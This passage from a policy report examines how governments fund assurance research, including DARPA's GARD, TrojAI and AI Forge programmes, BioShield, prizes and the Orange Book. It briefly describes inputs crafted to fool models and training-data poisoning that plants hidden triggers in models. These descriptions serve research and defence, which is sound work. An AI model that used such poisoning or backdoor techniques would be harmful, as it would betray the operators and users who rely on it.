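DARPA is still working on that gap. In February 2026 it invited proposals for CLARA, a programme to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, the branch of AI that derives conclusions by logical rules. Daigle (2026), in *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*, reports DARPA's complaint that developers usually add reasoning tools to a language model after building it, which gives only weak assurance.

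### Models that an enemy can fool

Two other programmes started in 2019 and dealt with the learned model itself. DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) addressed inputs that attackers craft to fool a model, such as a printed pattern that makes a camera system overlook a vehicle. Researchers had proposed many defences, but most were later broken. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine that a leading conference had just accepted, and bypassed six completely and one partly.

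The GARD teams therefore worked on testing as well as defences. Contractors and universities built Armory, a shared software tool that runs each defence against many attacks under the same conditions. They also built a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patterns designed to fool object detectors. Both the software and the photographs are public. When the programme ended in 2024, DARPA began passing its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

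TrojAI, an IARPA programme, dealt with sabotage during training. Someone who tampers with a model's training data can plant a hidden trigger. For example, the model might read a stop sign correctly unless there is a yellow sticker on it. Ordinary tests miss this because they never include the sticker. Research teams wrote software to inspect a finished model and estimate the chance that it contained a trigger. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran each team's software on models the team had never seen, about half of which had triggers, and posted the scores.

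A test in which half the models are clean is fair for comparing detectors, but nearly all the models in a real stock are clean. Most alarms there would probably be false, as they would be on the road with few armoured vehicles.

Neither GARD nor TrojAI solved its problem. DARPA's *AI Forge*, a 2026 report on open research questions, still calls for common measures of how models perform when attackers adapt to the defence. It also says that nobody can guarantee the integrity of training data on the scale of the internet, and that a very small number of altered files can plant a hidden weakness. The two programmes mostly left behind better ways of testing and some people who know how to use them. These are useful in a field where weak tests had made bad defences look good, but they fall short of the guarantee in GARD's full name, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception.

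Two later DARPA programmes are closer to use in the field. SABER, which began in 2025, is meant to build a model red team that can attack AI-enabled ground and air vehicles under realistic conditions and report how they fail. For ASIMOV, DARPA announced contracts at the end of 2024 with seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin and the University of New South Wales, to develop ways of measuring how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. The contractors are not building weapons or writing a moral code for them. An agreed scale of difficulty would help officers decide where a system may operate, but there is no ethical test comparable to the red team's attempt to take over a helicopter, and experts may disagree about the right answer. It is too early to know whether the services will use either programme's results.

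### AI Forge

DARPA's newest effort, AI Forge, drops much of the traditional format. DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of university science outside medicine, announced it in June 2026, working with CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models. The White House had asked the three bodies for such a programme in its AI Action Plan of July 2025.

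DARPA's stated reason for the programme is market failure. It says that some problems in military AI "lack immediate commercial payoff", so industry does not concentrate on them and they remain underfunded. Matthew Marge, the programme's manager, told a conference in August that "the market will not solve this organically" (Marge, 2026, *Frontier AI for National Security*).

In January 2026 the organisers held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. The resulting report sets out 15 challenges, five in each of three areas:

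- Interpretability means making an AI system's behaviour understandable to people. One challenge is to establish why a system failed when the cause lies many steps earlier.
- Control means getting a system to do reliably what its operators intend. One aim is a model that recognises the limits of its competence and asks a person for help when the stakes are high.
- Adversarial robustness means that a system keeps working under deliberate attack. The challenges include corrupted training data, opponents who learn from each attempt, and tests that are credible enough for officials to rely on when they certify a system.

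Some of this research does have potential commercial customers. A bank that uses AI agents would also pay to learn why one of them failed after a long series of steps. The case for public money is stronger when only governments have the need, as with an agent that must keep information at different classification levels separate. DARPA's word "immediate" allows for customers who appear later, but it also lets the agency describe research as neglected when companies might soon have paid for it.

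The companies help choose the problems, which is useful because they know where their models fail. Universities can rarely afford to study the largest models without help, and under Marge's plan the companies contribute computing power and credits for using their models, while government agencies supply data and examples of military use. In return, DARPA offers the companies more credibility in national security and a chance to "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. But a company that helps design the tests for its own products has an interest in what those tests leave out. DARPA and NSF lead the governing council that approves projects, which should limit this risk.

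DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information open to any university, described projects of $750,000 to $3 million "or higher", each lasting up to a year. Nearly 130 universities responded. The first call for proposals capped each budget at $1.5 million, excluding computing costs, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website. Each university could submit one proposal on one challenge. Riverside Research, a non-profit, collects the proposals. The council invites some teams to present in person, and Riverside Research then negotiates contracts with the winners.

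AI Forge teams should release their results under permissive open-source licences, and all their work must qualify as fundamental research, the government's term for work whose results scientists would ordinarily publish. Lead researchers must be American citizens or permanent residents. National laboratories, including Sandia, can't take part. Teams can therefore develop a general method for predicting failures, but people with security clearances will still have to test it on classified sensors.

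In October 2026 the Pentagon put AI Forge at $40 million, according to a press release reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. The release lists the programme among the subjects of a new agreement between the Pentagon and NSF, but does not give the number of years the money covers. At the first call's limit of $1.5 million per project, $40 million would pay for 26 projects, or fewer after administration and computing costs. The $40 million is less than 0.1 percent of what the Pentagon requested for AI and joint command systems in fiscal 2027.

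No award was public by late November. At the end of August the programme had 129 participating institutions and no active projects. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* later set out the agenda for a second round. This round cuts the challenges from 15 to nine and adds assurance as a fourth area. One new challenge is to keep the case for trusting a system up to date as conditions change, which suits models that developers retrain every few months better than a single certificate would.

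### British and European programmes

Britain's nearest equivalent to DARPA is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which has committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI, more than AI Forge's $40 million. Like HACMS, the programme aims for mathematical guarantees, in this case about what an AI system will do in a given setting. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists specialists in formal verification and in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. The programme is civilian, but a guarantee that worked for a power grid might also help a navy. The government's Laboratory for AI Security Research, whose partners include the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the defence ministry's science laboratory, started in November 2024 with £8.22 million.

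The European Union pays for defence research through the European Defence Fund. Its founding regulation set aside €2.65 billion for research and €5.3 billion for development between 2021 and 2027. These sums cover all military technology, so they are not comparable with the budget of a single AI programme. A project normally needs partners from at least three countries, which spreads knowledge but slows the start. The fund may not support lethal autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control over decisions to attack people. For prototypes and later stages, applicants must also show that at least two countries intend to buy or use the result. This requirement is sensible for a testing tool with one likely customer, but DARPA has no such general rule, and one would have excluded some of its best-known high-risk projects.

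### What happens when the money ends

In defence research, "transition" is the step from a finished project to a system that someone buys, uses and maintains. It often fails even when the research has succeeded, because the agency that paid for the invention and the office that would use it have separate budgets and are judged on different things. An officer running an aircraft programme answers for its cost and schedule this year. Security proofs would add to both, and their benefit would be hard to see because it consists of attacks that never happen.

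HACMS had a better start than most programmes because its managers designed it to include a way of putting the research into use. A second team developed tools for ground vehicles that people without specialist training could use, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*. DARPA later applied the techniques to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, and gave Rockwell Collins a contract to use them in US Navy programmes, according to Shephard Media's *Rockwell Collins selected for cybersecurity work*.

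Yet in April 2025, about eight years after the programme ended, DARPA was still urging the rest of the Pentagon to adopt the methods. It conceded that their complexity had kept contractors from using them widely. They are hard to learn for developers without the right background, and the tools are less polished than ordinary ones and need more time and money at the start. DARPA says later savings offset this, and it is funding another programme, PROVERS, to make the tools easier for non-experts. The agency is promoting its own invention, so its claim about savings deserves some caution. Its account of the obstacles is more believable, because it had no reason to exaggerate them.

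Through AI Forge, DARPA instead hopes to remove enough risk that frontier AI companies will invest in the same research themselves. The investment rule from earlier suggests this could work for the tool that predicts bad-weather failures, whose seller expected only to break even. If a university project raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, expected revenue rises from $20 million to $24 million and the company goes ahead. For the camouflaged-armour tool, the same improvement raises expected revenue from $15 million to $18 million, still less than the $20 million cost, so the Pentagon would have to pay the difference. Open licences also reduce what any one seller can charge.

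### Short programmes and long ones

AI Forge's projects last a year, but the Pentagon also gives universities much longer awards through the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI). In October 2026 it chose 20 teams from 451 initial submissions to share $150 million over five years, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards*. One team, led from Rutgers University, will try to combine machine learning with rule-based reasoning, much as CLARA does. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) reports that five universities will share that team's $7.5 million award.

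| Funding | Total | Length | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACMS aircraft project | $18.0m | 4.5 years | $4.0m |
| AI Forge project, first-round maximum | $1.5m | 1 year | $1.5m |
| Average five-year university award | $7.5m | 5 years | $1.5m |

A large AI Forge project and an average five-year award receive the same funding per year, so the choice between them is about duration. Short projects suit a field in which the models change every few months. A research question may become pointless within a year, and a five-year plan can commit a team to it anyway. Fixed terms also let an agency end a failing project without a dispute, and they bring in managers who know the current research. HACMS took only 16 months to produce a quadcopter that the programme's hackers could not break into.

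But a one-year project does not suit the people who do the work. A doctorate takes about five years, and a university cannot easily hire someone with only 12 months of funding. The grants may also be too small for some subjects. Respondents to the survey by O'Brien and colleagues had only moderate confidence that $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress in understanding how language models reason. An AI Forge team working on the same subject gets a fraction of that money for one year. DARPA plans new calls about every six months, and a team can apply again, but it would have to compete each time.

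Upkeep is a bigger problem for AI than it was for helicopters. The proofs about the quadcopter remain true as long as nobody changes its software, but a test of whether a recognition model can be fooled has to be revised as attackers find new methods. The nuclear laboratories had career staff for such work, whereas a university team will move on to other work when its contract ends.

The budget calendar makes a funding gap hard to avoid. Suppose an AI Forge project begins in January 2027 and demonstrates a useful test in January 2028. The President's request for fiscal 2029 is due a few weeks later, and the services will have settled most of it by then. If an officer gets funding for the test into that request, the money arrives in October 2028 at the earliest, nine months after the team's funding ran out. If the officer has to wait for the next request, the gap is 21 months. A stopgap funding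 law would lengthen either gap. Keeping two or three of the researchers on a small contract during the gap would cost little compared with the original project, but someone has to set that money aside before knowing whether the project will succeed.

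## Guaranteed purchases and prizes

A research agency pays for work whether or not it succeeds, and the result may be a finding that nobody has the money to use. With pull funding, funders promise in advance to buy or reward a successful result, which appeals to officials who cannot tell which company or method will succeed. The US government tried this on a large scale in biodefence, where it was almost the only customer for products against anthrax and smallpox.

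### The BioShield reserve fund

In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores made 22 people ill, five of whom died. The only licensed anthrax vaccine dated from 1970 and required six doses over 18 months. Drug companies had little reason to replace it. Developing a new vaccine can take 15 years and cost between $500 million and $1.2 billion, according to Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figures in GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007). The armed forces vaccinated their own personnel, but no company could know whether the government would buy a new vaccine for civilians, or at what price.

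Congress set aside $5.593 billion for the ten fiscal years from 2004, and the Project BioShield Act of July 2004 set the rules for how the health department could spend it. The Department of Homeland Security first had to determine that a germ, chemical or radiation source posed a material threat to the country. With the president's approval, the health secretary could then sign a contract to buy a stated quantity at a stated price, up to eight years before the product was likely to be licensed. The government paid when the company delivered acceptable doses to the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal store of emergency medicines. If the company missed the deadline, the government could end the contract and owe nothing.

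The purchase guarantee removed the risk that nobody would buy a finished product. The company still bore the risk that the product would fail, and had to pay its scientists until delivery.

### VaxGen

The first contract went to VaxGen, a small Californian biotechnology firm, in November 2004. It was worth $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, with the first 25 million due within two years. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) was already reimbursing VaxGen's costs under two development contracts, but the firm was at least a year from finishing its mid-stage trials. NIH officials told GAO that they had thought it was too early to buy the vaccine.

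One health department official put the vaccine's chance of success at 80% to 90%, but a key VaxGen official told GAO that the company had estimated 10% to 15%. Industry experts said that a vaccine at that stage typically had a 30% chance of success and needed another five to eight years.

By VaxGen's own estimate of its chances, the contract had an expected value of only $88 million to $132 million. A large drug company would have had to move scientists from profitable products to pursue it. VaxGen had much less to lose, and its managers were counting on the department to relax the deadlines. Fierce Biotech's *U.S. cancels VaxGen's $877M vaccine contract* described small companies jumping in where the government had hoped for large ones. Promising to pay only for success protects the buyer's money but doesn't screen out sellers who expect to fail.

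The requirements also kept changing. When VaxGen signed, nobody at the company, the health department or the FDA knew what data the FDA would require to allow the use of an unlicensed vaccine in an emergency. The FDA published draft guidance seven months later. The government also bought millions of doses of the old vaccine as a stopgap, which in VaxGen's view raised the standard its own product had to meet.

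VaxGen never had more than 120 staff, and key scientists left. In May 2006 the department gave it two more years, but in November the FDA stopped its next trial because the company couldn't show that the vaccine would remain stable in storage. The department cancelled the contract in December.

The government lost very little money, but the country lost years in getting a new vaccine. VaxGen kept about $2 million for security work that officials had required. In 2023, nearly 19 years after the VaxGen award, the FDA licensed a two-dose anthrax vaccine, Cyfendus. Its maker, Emergent BioSolutions, also made the old vaccine.

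### BARDA and payment before delivery

In the same month as the cancellation, Congress allowed the department to pay up to half of a BioShield contract at milestones before delivery. The same law created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to develop promising products until a purchase contract makes sense. BARDA's development contracts are push funding, and Congress took much of the money for them from the BioShield reserve. The table uses figures from the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*. Its rows add up to slightly more than the original sum because of rounding.

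| What happened to the $5,593 million reserve, 2004–2013 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Anthrax vaccine and treatments | $1,454m |
| Smallpox vaccine and antiviral | $1,085m |
| Botulism antitoxin | $476m |
| Radiation and nuclear treatments | $235m |
| Nerve agent treatment | $58m |
| VaxGen | $2m |
| Moved to BARDA for product development | $1,825m |
| Moved to basic research | $304m |
| Moved to pandemic flu | $137m |
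| Cancelled by Congress | $25m |

About a third of the largest pull fund in biodefence therefore ended up as push funding. The change was probably sensible, since most of the small firms could not finance years of trials, but it also showed companies that a later Congress could redirect a ten-year reserve. When the reserve expired, Congress began to fund purchases year by year, starting with $255 million for fiscal 2014. Developers objected that their managers and investors took a multiyear account more seriously.

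BARDA now buys later in a product's development. A BioShield solicitation for an antibiotic (BARDA, 2025) requires a drug that the FDA has already approved or whose plan for final-stage trials the FDA has reviewed favourably, a requirement VaxGen's vaccine would not have met.

By its 20th anniversary, BioShield had spent more than $12 billion and supported 39 products, according to *Project BioShield Act at 20 Years* (2024) from ASPR, the health department's emergency preparedness office, which runs BARDA. Three of the 39 already had approval. Of the other 36, 22 had since gained it, six were in late-stage development, and two were available under other rules. That is a good record, but BARDA picks candidates that have survived earlier trials, so the approval rate does not measure what the guarantee itself achieved. Some of the products have proved useful outside a terrorist attack, including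 the Ebola vaccine in African outbreaks and the smallpox vaccine against mpox.

ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the FDA had issued 110 approvals, licences and clearances for BARDA-backed products, up from 86 in January 2024. BARDA also works on pandemic flu and other natural diseases, so BioShield accounts for only some of these.

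The same document shows that a successful guaranteed purchase creates a continuing cost, because medicines expire and have to be replaced. ASPR estimates that replacing products that move from BioShield's budget to the stockpile's will cost $126 million in fiscal 2025 and $947 million in fiscal 2029. The president requested $750 million for the entire stockpile in fiscal 2026. ASPR prepares these estimates without weighing competing priorities, so they are closer to a wish list than a budget. Still, it plausibly warns that if the stockpile can't afford a product with no other customers, the maker may stop producing it, leaving the government without a drug it paid for.

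### Priority review vouchers

Congress has also tried a reward that takes almost nothing from the budget, the priority review voucher. Under the U.S. Code, a voucher entitles its holder to FDA action on one drug application within six months, compared with about ten for a standard review. The company that earns a voucher can sell it. AbbVie paid $350 million for one in 2015, and a few years later Bavarian Nordic sold the voucher it had earned for its smallpox vaccine for $95 million. The price fell as more vouchers came onto the market.

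Companies buy priority review vouchers because a drug that earns $1 billion a year may earn up to $330 million in four months. FDA staff then have to speed up their review of the buyer's application, perhaps for a drug that treats a common complaint, which takes time from other applications. The size of the reward is also unrelated to how useful the countermeasure is.

Congress created vouchers for defences against material threats in 2016 but let them lapse. The FDA has been unable to award new ones since 1 October 2023, although companies can still use old ones. A company that began work on a nerve-agent antidote in 2020 because of the voucher could therefore have finished it without receiving one. House Republicans had refused to add any FDA provisions to the preparedness bill that would have renewed the programme (Axios, July 2023), and another attempt to renew it failed in December 2024.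 But a February 2026 law extended vouchers for rare childhood diseases to September 2029 and ordered GAO to study whether they work, according to Akin.

### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

The best-known guaranteed purchase outside defence was for a vaccine against pneumococcal bacteria, which cause pneumonia and meningitis and kill children in poor countries. In 2009 Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation put $1.5 billion into an advance market commitment, a binding promise to subsidise purchases of a vaccine that met a published specification. The World Bank agreed to pay on schedule even if a donor was late.

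The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder stress in *Advance Market Commitments: Insights from Theory and Experience* (2020) that the scheme suited a product that was almost finished. Vaccines for rich countries existed or were close to approval, but the factories to supply poor countries had not been built. A company that built one would have faced the hold-up problem with a few large buyers.

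The contract dealt with that problem by paying for promised supply. Each company offered a yearly quantity for ten years and earned a share of the $1.5 billion fund equal to its share of the target of 200 million doses a year. A company that promised 30 million doses a year, 15% of the target, earned $225 million. It received this as a subsidy of $3.50 per dose, on top of a price of at most $3.50. The subsidy ran out after about 64 million doses, roughly two years' supply, and the company then had to keep selling at $3.50 or less.

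By 2020 the programme had immunised more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. People disagree about how much of this the commitment caused. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières argued that Pfizer and GSK had already developed their vaccines for profitable markets and that the fund handed them money they did not need. Kremer and his colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with one for rotavirus, which had no such commitment, and found that coverage in the eligible poor countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. They acknowledged that one comparison cannot show what would have happened without the commitment.

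The critics are right that the money did not lead to the vaccine's invention, but the economists have a fair case that it made the vaccine available sooner. The example is of limited use for AI because software costs almost nothing to copy, so a testing tool never has to wait for a factory. The pneumococcal model fits physical goods better, such as interceptors against small drones.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

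A prize works much like a guaranteed purchase, except that the sponsor pays teams for winning a competition rather than for supplying a product. DARPA ran its AI Cyber Challenge with ARPA-H, its health counterpart, from 2023 to August 2025. Teams had to build systems that find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. Volunteers maintain much of this software, and hospitals and power companies depend on it.

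The planned prizes came to $29.5 million. Small businesses received $7 million in the initial phase, seven finalists got $2 million each, and the top three shared $8.5 million. Teams therefore had $21 million before the final began, so the contest was not purely a pull arrangement. Winners had to agree to release their systems as open source.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reconstruct the final from the contest's records. Several of them competed, some on the winning team. Each system ran unattended for about 143 hours, with up to $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for commercial language models. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real programs. Most of the flaws were written by hand so that models could not have seen them in training.

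A system could earn up to 2 points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to 6 for a repair. Grouping related findings correctly earned up to 7 points, and grouping them wrongly could cost as many. Slow answers lost up to half their value. The organisers also reduced each score according to accuracy. The published penalties fit a simple formula:

multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of submissions that were correct. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, and one that was right half the time lost about 6%. The penalty left room to experiment but punished floods of bad reports, which had been exhausting the people who maintain open-source software.

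The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Systems at the semifinal a year earlier found 37% and repaired 25%. Better commercial models must account for part of that improvement, but nobody has separated their contribution from the teams'.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 at the time, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, 12 of which teams had repaired. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that engineers reproduced 27 issues, some of which were not security problems by the projects' own standards.

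DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives total spending of $359,000 on computing and models. It counts every successful submission as a task, even when several teams found the same flaw, which lowers the widely quoted cost of $152 per task. The same spending comes to about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws. Neither the per-task nor the per-flaw cost includes the prizes or two years of engineers' time. Even so, $6,600 is a low price for finding a flaw in software that hospitals use.

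Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for the runner-up, Trail of Bits, largely because its system kept working. The performance of two rivals dropped about halfway through, possibly because one program needed a terabyte of disk space. Another system crashed permanently after reporting the same flaw more than 1,200 times. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied existing methods would have finished in the top three.

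The teams' repairs were less trustworthy than the scores suggest. Even in two of the most accurate systems, 16% to 21% of the repairs were wrong. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) cites a manual review of 630 AI-written repairs in which 20% to 40% passed every automatic check but were still incorrect, so a contest that pays on automatic checks alone would have paid for those too.

### After the prizes

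All seven teams released their code. More than half a year later, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) reported in *OSS-CRS* that the systems were "largely unusable" by anyone else. Each team had built its system for the contest's cloud service, which the organisers had since shut down. The winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines. Chin and colleagues, who include members of the winning team, wrote a common framework that can run such systems on an ordinary computer, and used it to find ten new flaws in eight projects.

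DARPA and ARPA-H had foreseen some of this and added $1.4 million for teams that applied their systems to important software, capped at $10,000 per project. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Companies that run critical infrastructure were slower to respond. Theori, which came third and now sells its system, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some companies could not get permission, and others thought their own staff were enough. Trail of Bits kept its tool free and planned to spend part of its $3 million on upkeep, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*.

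Commercial AI has made finding flaws much easier. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (June 2026) described a partnership with OpenAI that found hundreds of bugs in its first week. Maintainers now struggle to sort real findings from false ones, so the contest's lasting contribution may be its requirement that a system prove each flaw and supply a repair.

### When a promise to pay works

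These cases suggest three conditions for pull funding. The sponsor must be able to say what it wants and check that it has got it. Developers must believe that the sponsor will pay. They must also be able to survive until it does. The last two are easy to put in numbers. A developer that spends everything at the start will go ahead if

p × c × R ÷ (1 + i)ᵗ > F

where p is the chance of technical success, c the chance that the sponsor then pays, R the reward, i the yearly cost of borrowing, t the years until payment and F the cost of the work.

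The camouflaged-armour tool from the worked example cost $20 million and had an even chance of success, so it needed a guaranteed price of $40 million if payment was certain and immediate. If the developer sees a 10% risk that a later Congress will back out, borrows at 15% and waits three years, the price has to rise to about $68 million. The tool was worth only $60 million to its buyer, so no sensible guarantee would be large enough. Milestone payments lower the required price by shortening the wait, which is why BARDA uses them.

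If a fifth of the results that pass inspection are faulty, the sponsor pays a quarter more for each good result and doesn't know which results are good.

### Prizes and guarantees for AI safety

Some AI evaluation tools easily meet the first condition. The government could hold back a few hundred classified images and several recognition models, then pay the firm whose tool best predicts which images fool which models. TrojAI similarly scored its teams on hidden models. Because developers keep retraining models, a yearly fee for predictions that prove accurate would suit the work better than one large prize.

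Broader claims are harder to judge. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, offered $250,000 in its SafeBench competition for new safety benchmarks, and had judges choose the winners because nobody can write a formula for a good benchmark. Prizes of $20,000 to $50,000 also reward research that universities were likely to do anyway. Failure is much easier to verify than safety. Patrick Levermore's *AI Safety Bounties* (2023) explores paying members of the public to demonstrate dangerous behaviour in AI models. Such a bounty doesn't require a definition of a safe model, but it does need rules against publishing or misusing the findings.

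Senators Cory Booker, Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds proposed the AI Grand Challenges Act in 2024. The bill would have had the National Science Foundation run AI prize contests, with security as one possible subject. The foundation depends on annual appropriations, so competitors would have had to trust future Congresses, much as BioShield's developers did. Putting the prize money in a separate account before the contest opened would reduce that worry, although Congress could still take it back.

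Contests can work for some defences against AI-enabled attack, as DARPA has shown with software flaws, and commercial customers now pay for some of the tools involved. Counter-drone systems are also easy to test, since a range officer can fly 50 drones at one and count how many get through. BioShield already supports biological defence, but its contracts cover only agents that Homeland Security has named as material threats, and a new pathogen designed with AI might not be among them. Officials could instead guarantee payment for a capability, such as producing a working antibody within a set number of days of receiving an unfamiliar virus's genetic sequence, and test it with a surprise sample. ASPR already prefers products that work against many threats. These products, together with defences against emerging diseases, make up about 65% of its estimated needs to 2029.

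Verification devices have the opposite problem. A government could specify a tamper-resistant chip that reports how much computing a data centre has done, and pay if the chip withstands six weeks of attack by a hostile team, as DARPA's helicopter software did. But there is so little demand for these devices before talks begin that c in the formula is close to zero.

One proposal gets round this by offering something other than money. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers and published by CNAS, suggested that the US government encourage chipmakers to build in such controls by making it easier to export chips that have them. Like a review voucher, this costs the Treasury little and has value only because a regulator already controls the company's access to customers. Large chipmakers can also afford to wait for their reward. The weakness is that a chip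 takes years to design, while export rules change with each administration and sometimes within one.

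## Compulsory evaluation: the case of computer security

A government can also try to create a market for assurance by requiring its agencies to buy only products that have passed an independent evaluation. Vendors then have to build better products to keep those customers, and nobody has to promise them a price in advance. The Pentagon tried this with computer security in the 1980s. It seemed well placed to succeed, because the American military had been the world's most important customer for computers since the 1940s, as MacKenzie and Pottinger point out in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997).

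### The problem of the shared computer

Early computers ran one job at a time, and the military could keep them in locked vaults. Time-sharing, which spread in the 1960s, let many people use one machine at once from separate terminals. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command wanted to run its cargo and passenger service on a time-sharing machine. Most of its flights were unclassified, but a few were secret, and some users would lack security clearance.

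*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) recounts what happened next, much of which Lipner took part in, first at MITRE, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, and later as a manager at a computer company. In 1970 a panel under Willis Ware of RAND reported that no existing technology could protect secrets on a machine that uncleared people also used. In 1972 a second panel estimated that doing without such machines cost the Air Force $100 million a year, and proposed an $8 million research programme.

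The second panel wanted designers to put the security checks into a core of the operating system called a security kernel. The kernel would check every attempt by a program to read or write data. It had to resist tampering and be small enough for engineers to analyse completely.

The kernel would enforce two main rules. Under the first, which came from the handling of paper documents, a person with a Secret clearance may read Secret files and anything less sensitive, but not Top Secret ones. Under the second, a program handling Secret data may not write to an unclassified file. Without that rule, an officer might unknowingly run a malicious program that copied a Secret file to a place where an uncleared colleague could read it. Engineers call these controls mandatory because users cannot switch them off, unlike discretionary controls, which let the owner of a file decide who may see it.

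The Air Force's main project to build such a system lost its funding in 1976, partly because some senior officials thought industry would solve any problem worth solving. Stephen Walker, who took charge of computer security policy in the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978, looked for a way to get industry to build secure systems. The government would publish criteria, vendors would build security into their normal products, and a government centre would grade the results.

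Walker suggested placing the centre in the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency. Bobby Inman, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, said he would go to the president to stop it. The centre opened inside the NSA in 1981.

### The classes from D to A1

In August 1983 the centre published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. The descriptions in the table follow the summary in the National Research Council's *The Orange Book* (1991). The counts come from Lipner and include some databases, network components and repeat evaluations of new versions.

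| Class | What the centre required | Evaluations completed, 1984–98 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing (for products that failed to reach a higher class) | not listed |
| C1 | Users can protect their own files from one another | 1 |
| C2 | Also logins and records that hold each user accountable | 32 |
| B1 | Also security labels on data, and mandatory controls that enforce them | 28 |
| B2 | Also a formal model of the security rules, a carefully structured design and an analysis of hidden ways to leak data | 6 |
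| B3 | Also a tamperproof core small enough to analyse and test | 5 |
| A1 | The features of B3, plus mathematical proof that the design fits the security model | 4 |

The hidden leaks that B2 addressed are called covert channels. For example, a program with access to secrets could keep the processor busy until a particular moment, and a second program without that access could read a message from the delay. Engineers found they could slow such leaks but not remove them all.

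Even at A1, the proof covered only the design. Two specialists in automated proof, Robert Boyer and J Moore, complained that one team could write the code while another separately proved things about a specification, and called the official standard "nonsense". Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI replied that vendors changed their code too fast for anyone to prove all of it, and that the proofs were meant to find design flaws early. DARPA's HACMS programme later produced proofs about the code itself.

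Officials at the centre thought of B1 as "training wheels". They expected vendors to get their existing products rated C2, add mandatory controls to reach B1, and then build the B2 to A1 systems that could hold secrets safely. But 61 of the 76 evaluations in the table ended at B1 or below.

### Free evaluations and long waits

The National Computer Security Center charged vendors nothing for evaluations, but they had to pay for training the evaluators, answering their questions and fixing any problems they found. According to *The Computer Security Evaluation Frequently Answered Questions*, which the centre wrote in about 1996, a vendor first had to show that its product had a market in defence or intelligence agencies. About five evaluators then spent seven to ten days on a preliminary review, usually at the vendor's site, to see whether the documents and test plans were ready. In the full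 evaluation, the team studied the design, ran the vendor's tests and added its own.

By then a C2 or B1 evaluation took about a year after the preliminary review. The centre recommended holding that review eight months before a product's release, so even if nothing went wrong, the rating would arrive about four months after the product went on sale. This delay was expensive because vendors could charge extra for a new security feature only until customers expected it as standard. *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, a chapter in a 1991 National Academies study of computer security, estimated that this happened within a year or two.

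The evaluation process had been worse in the 1980s. By 1990 the centre was finishing about five evaluations a year, and many of its evaluators had little experience of building or analysing complex systems. One staff member told the academies' committee, "We don't speed things up." Ratings often came out after a newer product had replaced the one the centre examined.

Vendors and evaluators also disagreed about what the book meant. IBM expected a C2 rating for RACF, its access-control software for mainframes, because an early draft of the book had given it as an example of a C2 product. In 1984 the centre rated it C1, apparently because a new file could contain leftover data from a deleted one. Lipner thinks IBM should have anticipated this. He has more sympathy for vendors of C2 and B1 products, who had to write extensive design documents that the book barely asked for. The evaluators said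 they needed the documents to understand the systems, but the vendors wrote them to satisfy the evaluators, and their own developers did not work from them.

The centre did find a reasonable way to handle updates. Once a product had a rating, a trained analyst on the vendor's staff could assess each change, and a government board would decide whether the new version kept the rating. This was much quicker than a fresh evaluation. A similar process would suit AI models, although the effects of retraining are usually harder to trace than those of a small change to a program.

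### "C2 by '92"

In July 1987 a government committee on information security ordered agencies and their contractors to have C2 protection by 1992 on shared computers that held classified or sensitive information. The order, which became known as "C2 by '92", required a much lower level of protection than the Orange Book's founders had hoped for. Lipner suggests that the shortage of highly rated products was one reason.

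The order did increase the number of rated products. The centre completed 20 evaluations by the end of 1990 and 56 in the next eight years. Most major vendors had their standard operating systems rated C2, so an agency that bought an ordinary system often got a rated one without seeking it. But the centre had completed only 30 evaluations by the end of 1992, and its busiest year was 1994, when it finished 17. An agency that wanted to meet the deadline would have had few products to choose from.

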